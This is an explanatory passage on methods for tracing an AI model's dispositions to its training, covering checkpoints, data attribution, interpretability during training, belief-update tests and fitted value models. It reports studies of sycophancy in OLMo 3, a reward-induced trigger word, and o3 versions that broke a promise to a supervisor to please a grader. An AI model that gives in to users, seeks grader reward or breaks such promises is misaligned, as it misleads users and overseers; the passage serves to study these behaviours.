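Researchers can study how a disposition in the weights formed if the developer saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that models are snapshots of a process that changes over time, and that researchers should study why a behaviour emerges instead of only trying to fix it afterwards.

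*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability for safety, covers the main ways to detect a value outside the model's features. One is model diffing, in which researchers compare the features or circuits of two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning.

Such comparisons can produce false positives. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction in which a network represents something, and current methods can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has moved. A computation can also persist while the parts that carry it out change, so someone who tracked only one attention head might conclude that a disposition had disappeared when in fact other heads had taken it over.

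Researchers can also watch mechanisms form during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, features for individual tokens and surface patterns appear first and more abstract ones later. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern, formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, they changed the architecture so that the whole induction circuit could form in one layer. One-layer models, which otherwise never gain this ability, then gained it. Removing the heads from a finished model could have shown only that the model still depended on them.

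A sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause inside the network. In a controlled experiment by Singh and colleagues, many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their small contributions added up to a sharp improvement. A disposition spread through the weights might develop in the same way, with no single component changing enough to be noticed.

In principle, watching a mechanism form could warn developers of a behaviour before it appears. But nearly all the evidence for this comes from researchers who studied a finished mechanism first, then went back through the checkpoints to see when it had formed. This method can't be used for boredom yet, because nobody has identified a finished mechanism for it.

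A forked run avoids that problem. Researchers continue training several copies of a model from the same checkpoint, change one thing, and compare the results. To find the lasting effect of a novelty bonus, a developer could train some copies with the bonus and others without it, then freeze them all and run them in the same agent loop. If the copies trained with the bonus consistently varied their work more, the bonus would be the cause, whether or not any feature represented novelty. Each condition would need several copies, because chance alone can make identical training runs turn out differently, as Zhong's 60 personas illustrate. The framework by van der Weij and colleagues could help measure which parts of training favour the trait.

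### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Forking a large training run is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to work back from a behaviour to the data that caused it. One method, TracIn, uses the gradient, which is the change in the weights that would most improve the network's prediction of a given text. It asks whether learning from a training example pushed the weights in a direction that also made the behaviour more likely:

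influence = sum over checkpoints of: learning rate × (gradient for the example · gradient for the behaviour)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. A large positive total suggests the example helped produce the behaviour.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested such methods on a behaviour with a known cause. Early in reinforcement learning, a small language model received extra reward for some of the answers in which it responded to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Several gradient methods picked out the responsible answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients did about as well, without any information about the behaviour. The methods had mostly identified the steps at which the model was learning something, and among those steps they did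 little better than chance.

Nautiyal also analysed new individual answers that the trained models generated. One method scored between 0.45 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, in five samples from three training runs. Two samples from the same model led to different conclusions.

Retraining gave a much clearer result than the gradients, which had mostly failed to identify the cause. In an earlier, similar set-up, training the model again without the specially rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of other answers made no difference. The gradients may have failed partly because the effect of a single example is, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) puts it, "distributed thinly" across a vast number of weights.

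Tracing is harder still if no particular examples are responsible. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the open model OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during a stage of training on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. Only 4 per cent of the conversations had more than one turn, and users corrected a fact in just 11 conversations. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect.

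The cause lay in how OLMo's developers had made the pairs. For about half of them, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer. Training on such pairs amounts to using this reward:

reward = log (probability that the large model writes the answer ÷ probability that the small model writes it)

This rewards anything that distinguishes the large model from the small one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often, and the student picked up this difference from answers that each looked neutral. When Blank and colleagues trained the student only on pairs made this way, it gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6 per cent. The ratio between the teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation across 15 students with different pairs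 of teachers.

Researchers can find the source of a disposition by varying how the data is made, even when no single example stands out. A tendency to change the subject could enter a model in the same way. But even when the cause of a disposition is spread through the data, the disposition itself needn't be spread through the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes "persona vectors", directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits, including sycophancy. Movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality. OLMo's tendency to give in could therefore have a corresponding feature.

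### Watching each lesson as it happens

Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes examining what a model learns from each example during training instead of tracing the behaviour afterwards. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that does simple maths in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts would get better at maths and also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire estimated how strongly the training signal from one such text would affect each of the model's features. The affected features included some for pirate speech and an unrelated one for "encouraging and positive language".

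Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the maths and discard the pirate style. Deleting the pirate direction from each update eventually fails, because the model learns what the data teaches in another way. Goodfire says that other methods avoid this, and that it has used interpretability during training to reduce false statements. These are the company's own claims. It acknowledges that its techniques have so far worked on relatively simple behaviours, and that a feature's meaning can drift during training.

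The method also depends on features that researchers can name. It might show that a novelty bonus was strengthening features for a curious character, but, like an autoencoder, it could miss a preference made up of many small changes with nothing obvious in common.

### Changing what a model believes

Behavioural tests can also detect a change in the weights without locating it, as long as researchers repeat them on different checkpoints. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study whether a model does what it believes its grader will reward. Such reward-seeking is hard to observe directly, because trying to please the grader and trying to help users produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

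Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that had no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set of documents, for example, OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. Another set reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never what AI models did, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of the easier method of stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test.

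The measure compares how often the two copies use the same style:

gap = log-odds of double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't − log-odds of double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another. This is evidence against later versions simply having become better at absorbing the documents.

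The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a task. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

With only the right-hand column, an observer would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

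The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. To validate the method, the researchers trained other models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so if it finds no effect in a new model, the documents may have failed to influence that model. This makes vigji's failure to reproduce the trend in Olmo 3 harder to interpret.

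Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader, so reward-seeking in their sense is not an example of a value without a representation. But their test doesn't require anyone to find the representation, so it could be adapted to boredom. One copy of an agent could read that graders reward variety while users want persistence, and another could read the reverse. If the agent changed topics much more often in the first case, it would be varying its work to please graders. If it changed topics equally often in both, it might have a habit that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

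### Fitting a model to the choices

Psychologists often describe a person's values by finding the mathematical model that best predicts their choices, and the same can be done with AI. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, describe work at Harvard's Kempner Institute that used a model of polite speech. Yoon and colleagues had developed it to explain what people say when, for instance, a friend asks about a terrible cake. Each possible remark has a total value:

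total = a × how informative it is + b × how kind it is + c × how well it presents the speaker

The speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt remark scores 2 for information and 0 for kindness, while a flattering one scores 0 for information and 2 for kindness. If a is 0.7, b is 0.3 and c is 0, the totals are 1.4 and 0.6, and in a simple version of the model the speaker is blunt 69 per cent of the time. Swapping a and b reduces this to 31 per cent. Researchers work backwards, estimating a, b and c from the remarks.

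Commercial models that reason before answering tended to favour information over kindness. Prompting them to make someone feel good changed that balance more than the same goal does in people. Murthy and Qian also followed eight combinations of starting model, preference data and training method. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training, and the starting model had a more persistent influence than the data or the method.

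This approach can detect a trade-off even if it is spread across millions of weights. But like the entropy scores in Crafter, it can't show that the network computes the quantities in the equation. The estimates also change with the prompt, so they describe a model in a particular setting.

For boredom, researchers could fit a similar equation to an agent's decisions to stay with a task or leave it, with one weight for repetition and another for lack of learning. Repeating the fit at successive checkpoints would show whether training had made the agent more sensitive to either. The task would have to vary repetition and learning separately, as the proposed four-symbol machine does, or researchers couldn't separate their effects.

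### Matching the method to the place

| Where the value lies | Method most likely to reveal it | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Probes or autoencoders, followed by steering | The network's activations |
| Control signal | Measuring a candidate quantity as the task changes, then holding it steady | Activations or program logs, and a formula for the quantity |
| Disposition in the weights | Forked training runs, or one behavioural test repeated across checkpoints | Saved checkpoints, and ideally control of the training |
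| Training loop or agent loop | Reading the source, checking what the reward favours, and the swap test | The code and rewards, or at least parts that can be exchanged |

The disposition in the weights is the hardest case, partly because outsiders rarely have the access they need to find it. Blank and colleagues could trace OLMo's behaviour to its source because its developers had released the training data and intermediate versions of the model. The study of o3 needed OpenAI's participation. Someone who can use a model only through a company's service can fit equations to its choices and sometimes run it in a different agent loop, but can't repeat its training with one thing changed.
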